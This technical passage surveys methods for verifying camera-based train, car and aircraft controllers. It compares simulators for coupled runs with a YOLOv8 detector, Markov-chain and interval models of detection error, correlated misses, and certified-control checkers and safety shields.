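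| Source of pictures | Responds to the train's movement | Responds to signal changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled stills | roughly | yes | successive pictures do not form one journey |
| Recorded video | no | no | shows only what happened during filming |
| Commercial train simulator | yes | yes | hard to align with the model's steps |
| Controllable 3D simulator | yes | yes | drawn images differ from camera images |

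**Sampled stills.** Gruteser and colleagues took stills from several videos of the track and grouped them by what they show, such as a stop signal, a permission signal or no signal. This keeps the aspect correct even if the model changes a signal at an unusual moment. However, if the program chooses stills by aspect alone, the view may jump between near and far while the model's train moves steadily forward, and the lighting can change just as abruptly. A real approach has no such jumps, so random sampling also weakens the link between misses in successive frames.

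Recorded video shows continuous motion, but as Gruteser and colleagues point out, it doesn't respond to the model. If the controller brakes, the filmed train keeps going. Engineers could partly fix this for a train because it can only move along the track. They could record where each frame was filmed and show the frame that matches the model train's position, so the frames would advance more slowly as the train braked. A car can also steer, so it would soon leave the filmed path.

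Signals are harder to repair because a video of a yard with n signals, each at stop or go, shows only one of 2ⁿ combinations. Covering every combination of ten signals would require 1,024 recordings of the same route, even if no signal changed during a recording.

A commercial train simulator draws new images as the train moves and lets the user operate it. Gruteser and colleagues report some successful experiments with one, but they found it complicated to handle because it does not work in discrete states. They would also have to set up a new instance for every run. Their published experiment compares six configurations with 500 runs each, so it would need 3,000 instances. Starting these one after another would take 50 hours if each took one minute.

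In a **controllable 3D simulator**, a program can place objects, set the weather, move the vehicle and read the true position of everything in the scene. CARLA, an open simulator for self-driving cars, is the best-known example. With a railway equivalent, the connecting program could set every signal to its value in the formal model and then request an image. Mismatches between the image and the model would come mainly from mistakes in that program, which engineers can test. But the detector would be tested on synthetic images, and *OSDaR-AR* (2026) reports that existing synthetic railway datasets cannot completely replace real recordings, even though they use realistic graphics engines.

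As a remedy, *OSDaR-AR* proposes augmented reality, which places virtual objects into real scenes. The technique is meant to provide better datasets, but it could also help with coupled runs. Engineers could film a route once and have a program draw each signal into the frames to match the model. One recording would replace the 1,024, and the background would be real, but the signals, which matter most, would still be artificial.

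### Detections without a position

YOLOv8's bounding boxes contain no distance, but the controller needs one to calculate how far the train may go. Gruteser and colleagues therefore place every detection at a fixed distance in front of the train.

The worked example assumes that every detected signal is 5 units ahead of the train. If the signal is 9 units away, the model places it 4 units too close, and the train stops early. If it is 2 units away, the model places it 3 units too far, and the controller may let the train drive past it. The recorded position also changes each time the same signal is detected. When the train is at position 33, the model records the signal at 38. At 35 it records 40, and at 37 it records 42, which is beyond the real signal.

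One alternative is a map of the yard. The program can then assign each detection to the nearest known signal ahead, which works as long as the map is right and no two signals stand close together. Another is to estimate the distance from the size of the bounding box. For a simple camera, the distance is approximately

distance = f · H / h

where H is the real height of the sign, h is the height of its box in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With f = 2,000 and a sign half a metre high, a box of 25 pixels means a distance of 40 metres. An error of one pixel changes this by less than 2 metres. At 100 metres the box is only 10 pixels high, and if the detector draws it one pixel too small, the estimate becomes 111 metres.

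This formula would not work with randomly sampled stills, because the size of the box depends on how far the camera was from the signal during filming, which may be unrelated to the distance in the model. Engineers who want the detector to supply positions therefore need stills that match the model in distance as well as aspect.

### Discrete steps and continuous time

In each cycle of the demonstrator, either the yard changes or the train moves. In a 3D simulator, as on a real railway, both happen at once, and whether the train broke the rules can depend on the order of events.

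Suppose the simulator reports its state to the model once per second. In one run, the train passes the signal at 0.4 seconds and the signal returns to stop at 0.7 seconds, which is normal operation. In another run, the signal returns to stop at 0.4 seconds and the train passes it at 0.7 seconds, which is a violation. The report at one second is the same for both runs, with the train past the signal and the signal at stop. More frequent reports make this problem rarer but do not eliminate it. The simulator therefore has to report each change with its exact time, so that the connecting program can execute the model's events in the right order.

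Positions raise a similar difficulty. If the model uses whole units and the simulator reports the train at 40.3, rounding to 40 puts the train exactly at the signal and hides that it has gone past. Rounding up is safer for this requirement, but it would count a train at 39.8 as already at the signal, which may raise a false alarm for a requirement that the train keep its distance.

In the demonstrator's cycle, the model does not change while YOLOv8 processes an image, so detection takes no simulated time. A real train moving at 5 metres per second travels one metre while a detector spends 0.2 seconds on an image. SimB's interface could represent this delay because the program returns a time with each event. The program could report the detection 200 milliseconds after the image, and other events could happen in between. It would be better to enter a delay measured on the train's own computer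 than to run the simulation in real time. In real time, a faster test machine would shorten the delay and make the train look safer.

Gruteser and colleagues suggest co-simulation as a next step. In co-simulation, two simulators take turns advancing and exchange values at agreed times. ProB's developers were already familiar with the idea. An earlier research project, ADVANCE, included first experiments with ProB on systems that mix discrete steps and continuous change, including a train controller. As part of the same project, Bendisposto, Clark and colleagues described a framework for connecting several simulators.

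### A monitor in place of the state machine

A coupled run does not need a state machine alongside it. For Dreossi and colleagues' braking system, a simulator can record the distance to the obstacle, and a program called a monitor can compute the robustness value by evaluating an STL formula on the trace.

For the train, the simulator would store the signals and the track, draw the images for YOLOv8 and move the train as the controller commands. The monitor would receive only the distance d to the stop signal and evaluate G(d > 0). Since the same program draws the signal and stores its aspect, nobody has to keep two descriptions of the yard consistent. Time is continuous, except that the simulator records its values at intervals.

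Unlike the state machine, this arrangement has no list of enabled events, so engineers cannot use ProB to search all the controller's possible steps before connecting a detector, or use the event conditions as a safety shield. The monitor can report that d fell below zero, but to find out whether the detector was wrong at that moment, engineers must also record the true signal and compare it with the detector's output. The monitor also checks only the runs that take place.

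A flight example shows a way around the last limitation. Bansal, Wang and colleagues, in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tested software that lands a small aircraft by camera. Their simulation loop has these steps:

1. CARLA draws what the aircraft's camera sees.
2. The perception software locates the landing pad in the image.
3. The planner computes a path to the pad, and the controller follows it.
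4. Gazebo, a physics simulator, computes the aircraft's new position and orientation and sends them to CARLA for the next image.

The group needed both simulators because CARLA supports only ground vehicles by default, and Gazebo's images are too unrealistic to test perception. The two simulators have to match only in the aircraft's position and orientation. If the message from Gazebo arrives late, the camera image shows where the aircraft was a moment earlier.

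Instead of a temporal-logic monitor, Bansal and colleagues use a tool called Verse, which treats the whole loop as a black box. It runs the simulation from randomly chosen starting states and uses the results to estimate Reach(X₀, t), the set of all states the aircraft could be in at time t if it started anywhere in the set X₀. With L for the landing zone, U for the unsafe states and T for the landing time, the requirement is

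Reach(X₀, T) ⊆ L, and Reach(X₀, t) ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

The requirement is that every possible flight ends in the landing zone without entering an unsafe state on the way. A monitor could check this for a single flight using the STL formula G[0,T] (not in U) ∧ F[T,T] (in L). Verse's guarantee also covers starting states that nobody simulated, but it is probabilistic because Verse estimates the reachable set from samples and has no equations for the perception software.

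### Railway simulators in 2025 and 2026

Car researchers have the CARLA simulator, which Bansal and colleagues could extend to aircraft. Gruteser and colleagues wrote in 2024 that comparable tools were still rare for railways, though several were under development. One of those they cite, TrainSim, generates camera and lidar datasets, which is a different task from responding to a controller.

Deutsche Bahn and the French railway operator SNCF built a more detailed simulation for a European project on automated trains. The report *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2025) describes a digital copy of a Hamburg suburban railway line in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. A simulated French train carries three cameras and a lidar, and the obstacles include a van, a trolley, a rock and wooden pallets.

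The simulation was meant to produce training data for detectors, and its scenes are static. The group lowered the sensor resolution to save computing time, and they list moving objects, rain, fog and a comparison with real data as future work. A coupled run of the shunting locomotive would need moving objects most urgently, because the signals have to change and the train has to move while the detector is running.

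Railway simulators that respond to a driver already exist. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) used one called RailSET at the German Aerospace Center, with an original control panel and a projector for the view ahead. RailSET was built for experiments with people, so to test a detector in it, engineers would have to feed the images directly to the network, replace the driver's controls with commands from the controller, and give the formal model access to the signals.

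Other recent work has concentrated on recorded images. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) presents recordings with more than 7 million annotations. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) introduces what it calls the first benchmark suite for railway perception, with tasks such as detecting tracks and objects. These resources make isolated tests much better. Engineers could also use stills from such recordings in a coupled run, but the recordings cannot show what the camera would have captured if the train had braked.

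The tools for the formal model are further along. ProB can already load yard layouts from railML, a standard format for exchanging railway data, and lists a railML certification in July 2026. If a 3D simulator could build its scene from the same file, the model and the pictures would at least start with the same tracks and signals in the same places.

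## Replacing the detector with measured error rates

The hardest part of running a real detector in the loop is finding pictures that match the model. Engineers can avoid this by replacing the detector with a random component. When the model's signal is at stop, this component outputs "stop" with some probability and something else otherwise, and the controller reacts as it would to a real detection.

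### Hand-set rates in the 2023 shunting-yard model

KI-LOK worked this way in 2023, before it connected YOLOv8. Leuschel and colleagues say the formal model covers only the outer shell of the system, including the decision to brake.

The group first model-checked the steering on the assumption that every detection is correct. It then set a probability for each kind of detection error by hand and used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how often the train gets into danger. Requiring that the train never get into danger is too strict when the detector sometimes errs, so the group provisionally required the train to complete its drive safely with a probability of at least 99.9% and to carry out its order with the same minimum probability.

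Even if no run ends in danger, engineers need 2,995 runs to support the safety target at 95% confidence, because 0.999^2995 is about 0.05. Doing that many runs is easy with a random component, which only draws a number, but the result depends on the error rates someone chose.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Engineers can also measure the rates. A confusion matrix counts, for each true state, how often the detector reported each possible state. Here is an invented one for the train:

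| True signal | Reported stop | Reported go or nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| go | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the random component's probabilities. If the signal is at stop, the component reports this with probability 0.8 and misses it with probability 0.2.

Suppose the camera takes five pictures of a signal before the train passes it, the signal does not change, and the controller halts at the first report of "stop" until a person releases the train. This is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. The states here are the number of pictures taken so far, "halted" and "passed". At a stop signal, each picture leads to "halted" with probability 0.8 and to the next picture with probability 0.2, so

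P(train passes the stop signal) = 0.2^5 = 0.00032

At a go signal, the train halts needlessly with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or about 0.23. A route with three stop signals would barely meet the 99.9% safety target, and a route with four would miss it.

A rate set by hand could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which can change the result much more than twofold. With a miss rate of 10% instead of 20%, the probability of passing the stop signal falls to 0.00001, which is 32 times lower.

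Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. The group divided the distance into five classes and the angle into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. The results for the angle were:

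| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

These probabilities, with a similar table for the distance, replace both the camera and the network. The group added a simple controller and rules for how the aircraft moves, then gave the whole model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centre line, or ever turns more than 35 degrees away from it. It does this without sampling runs.

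The published code is short enough that a reader can trace one failure by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.266 the controller turns it right, usually because TaxiNet has wrongly reported that it is heading left. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. With probability 0.037 another misreading makes the controller turn right again, which exceeds the permitted angle. The product is about 0.0098, so the aircraft violates the requirement within two moves about 1% of the time. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for a horizon of 30 steps.

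The zero in the table is a weak point. TaxiNet never output "right" for an aircraft heading left, so this error is impossible in the Markov chain. But zero errors in 2,101 images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals with a tool called FACT, but they left out the errors that had not occurred in their data. FACT was also much slower than PRISM, and could not analyze a horizon of more than four steps within two hours.

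### Intervals that allow for limited data

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each single rate with an interval. The interval is meant to account for error from estimating the rate on a limited number of images and from using one rate for a range of situations. For example, a detector may find an obstacle more often at 20 metres than at 25, but a model that treats 20 to 25 metres as one state has only one rate for both.

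Their model is an interval Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some steps are open choices without probabilities, such as exactly how a car moves within a rounded position. In the interval version, each probability can lie anywhere between two limits. A model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability of a safe run across all combinations of choices and permitted probabilities.

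They build the detector's part of the model in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a confidence interval for the share of images in which the detector finds the obstacle. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level.
3. Fit a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) to all the data, read off how much the detection probability changes across the bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

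For example, if the confidence interval for a bin is 0.70 to 0.88 and the curve changes by 0.08 across the bin, the final interval is 0.62 to 0.96. Narrow bins contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider, but the third step extends the intervals of wide bins more.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting model is "conservative with high probability". To get an overall confidence of 95% with 20 bins, they would give each bin a confidence of 1 − 0.05/20, or 99.75%. The chance that at least one of the 20 intervals is wrong is then at most 5%. If all 20 are right, the true probability of a safe run lies between the two values from the model checker. The 95% is the confidence that the collected data gave correct intervals, not the probability that the car is safe, so a model can be conservative even if it puts the probability of a safe run between 20% and 40%.

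The proof also assumes that the extension in step 3 is at least as large as the real change within each bin. This could fail if the detector has a blind spot at a particular distance, because a smooth curve would miss it. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work.

They tested the method on an emergency braking system in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of YOLO11 as the detector. The controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and it brakes only while YOLO11 detects the obstacle. As in Dreossi and colleagues' example, the car must stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

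The group measured detection rates over 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 images with known distances. They then made 500 separate drives with the braking system switched on, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these, which puts the true collision rate between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. This rate is far too high for a real braking system, but the result is useful for testing the prediction.

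| Method | Did its range contain the measured result? |
|---|---|
| Single rate per bin | never |
| Confidence intervals without the extension | only with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve itself | not with narrow bins |
| Full method | at every bin width |

Using the logistic curve directly had looked much better in an earlier experiment with an artificial detector. That detector's true detection probability followed a logistic curve exactly, which YOLO11's does not. The full method also worked in that experiment, though its ranges became very wide when the bins were large.

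The main remaining doubt is whether the 181,000 images are independent. They come from only 500 drives, so each drive supplied about 360 images, or eight or nine per 5-metre bin. The Clopper–Pearson formula treats every image as an independent trial, but successive images of the same parked car are nearly identical. If the detector succeeds or fails on all of a drive's images in a bin together, the bin has about 500 independent trials instead of 4,300, and its interval should be almost three times as wide. The ranges did contain the measured result, so dependence between images did no visible harm here, but the proof does not cover it.

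### When misses come together

The train's probability of 0.00032 is correct only if the misses are independent. If they are fully correlated, the probability is 0.2, which is 625 times higher. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it counts results per picture, not per approach.

Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 80% of approaches take place in good light, where the detector misses 5% of pictures, and 20% in bad light, where it misses 80%. Overall it still misses 20%, since 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the misses are independent once the light is fixed, the probability of missing all five is

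0.8 × 0.05^5 + 0.2 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.066

| Relation between misses | Share of pictures missed | Probability of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 20% | 0.032% |
| depends on the light | 20% | 6.6% |
| fully correlated | 20% | 20% |

Lighting strongly affects TaxiNet's accuracy. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet was right on 964 bright images and reported one particular wrong heading on 44. On dark images, it was right on 499 and reported the same wrong heading on 621. A single matrix for all images would average the two conditions and so understate the error rate for an aircraft taxiing in the dark.

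Engineers can check for this in recorded approaches by counting how often a miss follows a miss. If misses were independent, this rate should equal the overall miss rate of 20%, but in the example with good and bad light it is 65%. They could then make the random component depend on its previous result, so that it misses with probability 0.65 after a miss. The probability of five misses in a row is still only 0.2 × 0.65^4, or about 0.036. This is too low because each further miss makes it more likely that the light is bad, and the component's miss probability depends only on the previous result. Choosing the light once at the start of each run and using a separate matrix for each condition works better.

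Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from the same distribution as the images taken in operation, and that this distribution does not change. The assumption matters most where they add a checker, which examines values inside the network and rejects 17.9% of the images. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, this happens with probability 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the checker rejects an image because the sun is shining into the camera, the next nine pictures will probably have the same problem. In this case the error is on the safe side, since it only means that the aircraft aborts more often than calculated.

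### Six channels for one obstacle

Multiplying miss rates is riskier when the result is used as evidence that a train is safe enough to run. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates how often an obstacle detector on a driverless freight train would miss an obstacle. It takes the tolerable rate to be 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

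Their design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. Apart from rare hardware and voting faults, the train therefore fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

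Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The calculation is:

- Both channels of a module miss: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- All three modules miss: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- Misses per hour: (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The result is about 300 times better than the target. A single module would fall far short of the target. The paper puts the single-module rate at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give (2/24) × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This mistake does not affect the result for the full system.

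This result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. At two encounters a day, the target allows about 1.2 misses per million encounters. If one encounter in 500,000 involves an obstacle invisible to all six channels, such as a dark object in deep shadow, the system will miss more often than the target allows, however rarely the channels fail for other reasons. In terms of a single channel, the system fails the target if more than about one in 33,000 of that channel's misses has a cause that makes the other five miss too.

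To support their assumption of independence, Gleirscher and colleagues require separate cameras, processors and power supplies, and expect the sensors to recognise fog, snow or sandstorms and trigger an emergency stop. For the two channels of a module, they propose using a program to find the pixels essential to each channel's decision and a χ² test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

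This could show that two channels work in much the same way, but it is indirect evidence about their errors. Two programs can rely on different parts of an image and both still fail because the object has too little contrast. Comparing their misses would be more direct, but a test set would need millions of independent obstacle encounters to reveal a shared cause as rare as one in a million. The paper's claim that such a detector is "already certifiable today" therefore seems too strong.

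### What the real network adds

Multiplying rates cannot show whether the misses are independent. Running the real network can, but only if the pictures arrive in a realistic order.

KI-LOK's demonstrator samples its pictures at random, so each detection is independent of the earlier ones. YOLOv8 always gives the same output for the same picture, so if it misses 20 out of 100 stop pictures, each draw has a 0.2 probability of being a miss. The probability of missing the signal in all five draws is then 0.00032, the same as in the Markov chain. For this purpose, running the real network is equivalent to sampling from its confusion matrix. Gruteser and colleagues mention that they could have extracted such matrices and used the probabilities in the simulation instead.

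To restore the correlation between misses, the program could choose one filmed approach at random for each signal and take all pictures for that signal from it, in order of distance. If the detector fails throughout the approaches filmed in low sun, some simulated trains will then miss the signal five times in a row. The number of separate approaches would limit the evidence, so a thousand frames from three videos would count as only three samples.

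Error rates are the better choice when engineers want to analyze every possible sequence of errors or study very rare events. Engineers could not practically run enough simulations to measure a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They can also use error rates to work out how good a detector must be before it exists. If the limit is one passed stop signal per 1,000 approaches, and the detector gets five pictures per approach, it may miss up to 25% of pictures if its misses are independent, but only 0.1% if they are fully correlated.

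Running the real network is better at preserving errors whose causes nobody has identified. Engineers can build separate matrices for bright and dark scenes only if they already suspect that light matters, and each further condition divides the data again. TaxiNet's five distance classes and three heading classes make 15 states. Dividing the 11,108 images among those states and eight combinations of light and weather would leave an average of about 93 images in each group. Running the real network on an ordered series of pictures requires no such division, and when a run fails, engineers can look at the pictures that the detector got wrong.

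## Checkers and safety shields: what each can and cannot catch

Running the real network in the loop reveals a detector's errors but does not prevent accidents, which is the purpose of KI-LOK's checker and safety shield. The checker inspects a detection before the controller receives it, and the shield inspects an action before the train carries it out.

If YOLOv8 reports a stop signal as Sh1, the checker can compare this report with the image and discard it. The checker cannot catch a signal that YOLOv8 misses entirely, because there is no report to inspect. If the controller then commands the train to drive on, the shield can block that command.

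### Certified control

KI-LOK based its checker on the architecture proposed in *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls for a monitor for self-driving cars that is verifiable (small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents in a wide range of typical conditions).

A safety monitor should be sensitive, meaning it intervenes when there is danger, and tolerant, meaning it doesn't intervene otherwise. A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive, and one that never intervenes is tolerant, but a conventional monitor has to interpret the scene well to be both, and software that does this is too complex to verify. For example, suppose a monitor brakes when enough lidar points are close to the car. A threshold high enough to ignore falling snow may also make it ignore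 a motorcycle, while a low one makes it brake for snowflakes. The monitor could include an algorithm that recognises snow, but that would need verifying too.

Certified control leaves the interpretation of sensor data to the main software, which must supply evidence, called a certificate, that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate. The design relies on checking an answer, which is often much easier than finding one. A certificate contains the proposed action, some sensor data with the sensor's digital signature (so that the main software cannot alter the data) and, if needed, an interpretation such as the position of the lane lines.

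In the lidar version, the main software removes the points it considers snow and submits the rest. The monitor then checks that

- no submitted point is closer than the car's stopping distance,
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane, and
- the gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed a fixed limit.

Each lidar point shows that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If neighbouring beams are at most 10 centimetres apart in both directions, an object 12 centimetres wide and high must block at least one of them. That beam would have returned a point closer than the stopping distance, which the first check excludes. If the main software mistakes a real obstacle for snow and deletes its points, the deletion leaves too large a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

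Jackson's group tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When the researchers changed the main software to delete the cables too, the monitor rejected the certificate.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate, including its libraries. The monitor's small size matters because proofs take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. They wrote the proof for their 32 lines by hand. It does not cover objects thin enough to fit between the beams, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

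A camera provides weaker evidence because a pixel does not show that the space in front of it is empty. For lane lines, the group's monitor tests whether the reported lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether the image contains matching markings. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It also rejected lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars.

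### The train-sign checker

The certificate that Roßbach and Leuschel use for train signs contains the original image, the reported class and the bounding box. Their checker processes it in five steps:

1. Crop the image to the box, scale it to 206 by 206 pixels and convert it to grey.
2. Find the contours, which are the outlines of shapes, and discard those that are too small or too large.
3. Calculate the area of each remaining contour and fit a line through it to measure its orientation.
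4. Look for two contours that do not overlap and whose areas and orientations differ by at most 20%. These should be the sign's two semicircles.
5. Accept the detection if their orientation is within 18 degrees of the value for the reported class, which is 0 for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

The permitted ranges do not overlap, so the semicircles of a stop signal would have to appear tilted by at least 27 degrees before the checker could accept it as Sh1.

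As published, the 20% limit on orientation in step 4 is strictest for the stop signal, Sh0, where a false rejection is most dangerous. If one semicircle of a Wn7 measures 90 degrees, the other may measure anything from 72 to 108, but if one semicircle of an Sh0 measures 2 degrees, the other must measure between 1.6 and 2.4. A pair at 2 and 3 degrees fails, although both are almost level. The rule may have contributed to the many false rejections of stop signals that Gruteser and colleagues later observed. A fixed tolerance in degrees would avoid the problem.

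Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker in isolation on the 43,638 pasted signs described earlier:

| YOLOv8 version | False positives without and with checker | Correct detections without and with checker | Share of correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 14.9% |
| small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 14.8% |
| medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 10.0% |

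Across the three versions, the checker removed all but 5 of 14,086 false positives. It takes about 0.7 milliseconds per detection, less than the network itself. Roßbach and Leuschel call the loss of recall minor. That is fair for a benchmark, but it understates the problem on a train, because with the small version the number of signs that never reach the controller rises by almost a quarter, from 16,848 to 20,807.

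The test images also favour the checker. A program made all the signs from a small number of originals by mirroring, rescaling, blurring, brightening or darkening them, or by adding noise. The checker distinguishes classes by orientation, but none of these changes tilts a sign, so the images show little about how it would handle a signal on a leaning post or one photographed at an angle.

The checker is an unverified prototype in Python. Roßbach and Leuschel plan to prove that a later version follows its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. One published condition compares a contour's area with the height of the image, probably by mistake, and proving that the program follows the specification would not necessarily reveal this. The specification also does not cover which track a signal belongs to, so a genuine Sh1 for the neighbouring track passes every test.

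### A formally developed checker for track paths

The B method could help with the missing proof. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) uses it to develop a program that checks whether a network's predicted path for the track is consistent with physical and geometric constraints. Lecomte calls the program a safety controller, but it is a checker in the sense used here because it inspects a perception result.

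Railway track suits geometric checks better than most objects because the distance between the rails is fixed and trains cannot take sharp bends. But a check that uses only geometry can accept a path the train will not follow, because two parallel tracks both have the right gauge, as do both branches at a set of points.

Lecomte runs the program on a computing platform built for safety-critical software and describes the work as an ongoing proof of concept. The work illustrates how to apply formal proof to the checker but includes no error rates to compare with those of the train-sign checker.

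### How a checker adds to the misses

A checker that only accepts or rejects can never restore a missed signal. If the detector finds a share r of the signals and the checker accepts a share a of the correct detections, the controller receives a share r × a. Suppose the detector finds 95% and the checker accepts 80%:

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

The detector and checker together miss 24% of signals, compared with 5% for the detector alone. With a perfect detector, they would still miss 20%. Engineers can make the detector report more low-confidence signals and rely on the checker to remove the false ones, but they cannot reduce the miss rate below 20% without changing the checker.

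The difference grows over a whole approach. With five pictures and independent errors, the detector alone has a probability of 0.05^5, about 3 in 10 million, of missing the signal in all five. For the pair, the probability is 0.24^5, about 8 in 10,000, roughly 2,500 times as high. If the checker rejects the same leaning signal in every picture, the probability is much higher.

Whether it is dangerous for the checker to reject a correct detection depends on the signal. Rejecting a correct Sh1 may make the train wait longer than necessary, but if the checker rejects a correct Sh0, the controller does not receive the detection that would make it stop the train.

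The lidar monitor avoids this problem because it lets the car continue only with a valid certificate. If the main software cannot supply one, the car stops. In the lane-line version, the monitor commands a stop if no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds. KI-LOK's train, by contrast, needs a certificate only to act on a detected sign, so when YOLOv8 misses a stop signal, no certificate is produced and the train continues.

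Engineers could reverse this rule and let the train continue only with evidence that there is no stop signal ahead. Lidar can provide evidence that there are no large obstacles, but there is no equally simple way to prove that a camera image contains no stop signal. The train needs another source of information about where to expect signals.

### A shield that knows where the signals are

In KI-LOK, Gruteser and colleagues built a shield into the formal model to check detections against a map of the yard. If the detector misses a signal that is on the map, the shield disables the events that move the train, so the train stops in front of the signal. The shield also makes the controller ignore detections at positions where the map has no signal.

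The toy machine shows the effect. Its *pass* event was enabled when the reading was "go" or "nothing". With a map, the machine knows that there is a signal, so the condition becomes:

```
SELECT  position = near & reading = go
```

The shield rules out the sequence "approach, miss, pass" because it requires a detection at the signal, and a miss sets the reading to "nothing". But if the detector can also misread "stop" as "go", the model checker finds a new counterexample, "approach, misread, pass", because the shield cannot check whether a detection is correct.

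| Detector output | Train-sign checker | Shield with known positions |
|---|---|---|
| no detection of a stop signal | has nothing to inspect | stops the train |
| stop signal reported as Sh1 | usually rejects it | lets the train pass |
| signal reported on empty track | usually rejects it | ignores it |
| correct report of a signal for another track | accepts it | depends on the detail of the map |

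In KI-LOK's coupled runs, the checker and shield together were less safe than the shield alone. In principle, the two should complement each other well, because when the checker rejects a misread signal, the reading becomes "nothing" and the shield stops the train.

The shield also depends on the map. Suppose workers put up a temporary stop signal that the map does not show. The shield does not require a detection there, so it does not stop the train if YOLOv8 misses the signal. If YOLOv8 finds the signal, the shield discards the detection because the map shows no signal there. Without the shield, that detection would have stopped the train. If workers have removed a signal that the map still shows, the shield keeps the train waiting for YOLOv8 to detect it.

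The shield also needs an accurate estimate of the train's position. If the estimate is 20 metres behind the true position, the shield blocks movement 20 metres too late.

Simulation cannot reveal such mistakes if the formal model supplies both the yard and the map, because the two always match. Engineers could test for them by giving the shield a separate copy of the map with some signals deleted or moved.

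### A shield for uncertain readings

The known-position shield does not catch a misread signal because it acts on a single reading. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a set of possible readings and permits an action only if it is safe for all of them.

They obtain the set by conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this method takes labelled images that the network has not trained on and records the network's confidence in the correct answer for each. It then sets a threshold that this confidence reaches for, say, 95% of the images, with a small correction for their limited number. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose confidence reaches the threshold.

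Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the detector gives "stop" a confidence of 0.50, "go" 0.45 and "nothing" 0.05. A controller that uses the most likely label would stop the train, but a slightly darker image might reverse the order of "stop" and "go" and let the train pass. With conformal prediction, the set is {stop, go} for both images. Driving on would be unsafe if the correct label is "stop", so the shield blocks it.

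Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. Their network assigns each camera image to one of 15 combinations of distance and heading. For each combination and each steering action, PRISM calculates the risk of failure over the next few steps if the vehicle then steers as safely as possible with perfect perception. The shield blocks an action if this risk exceeds a limit λ for any combination in the set.

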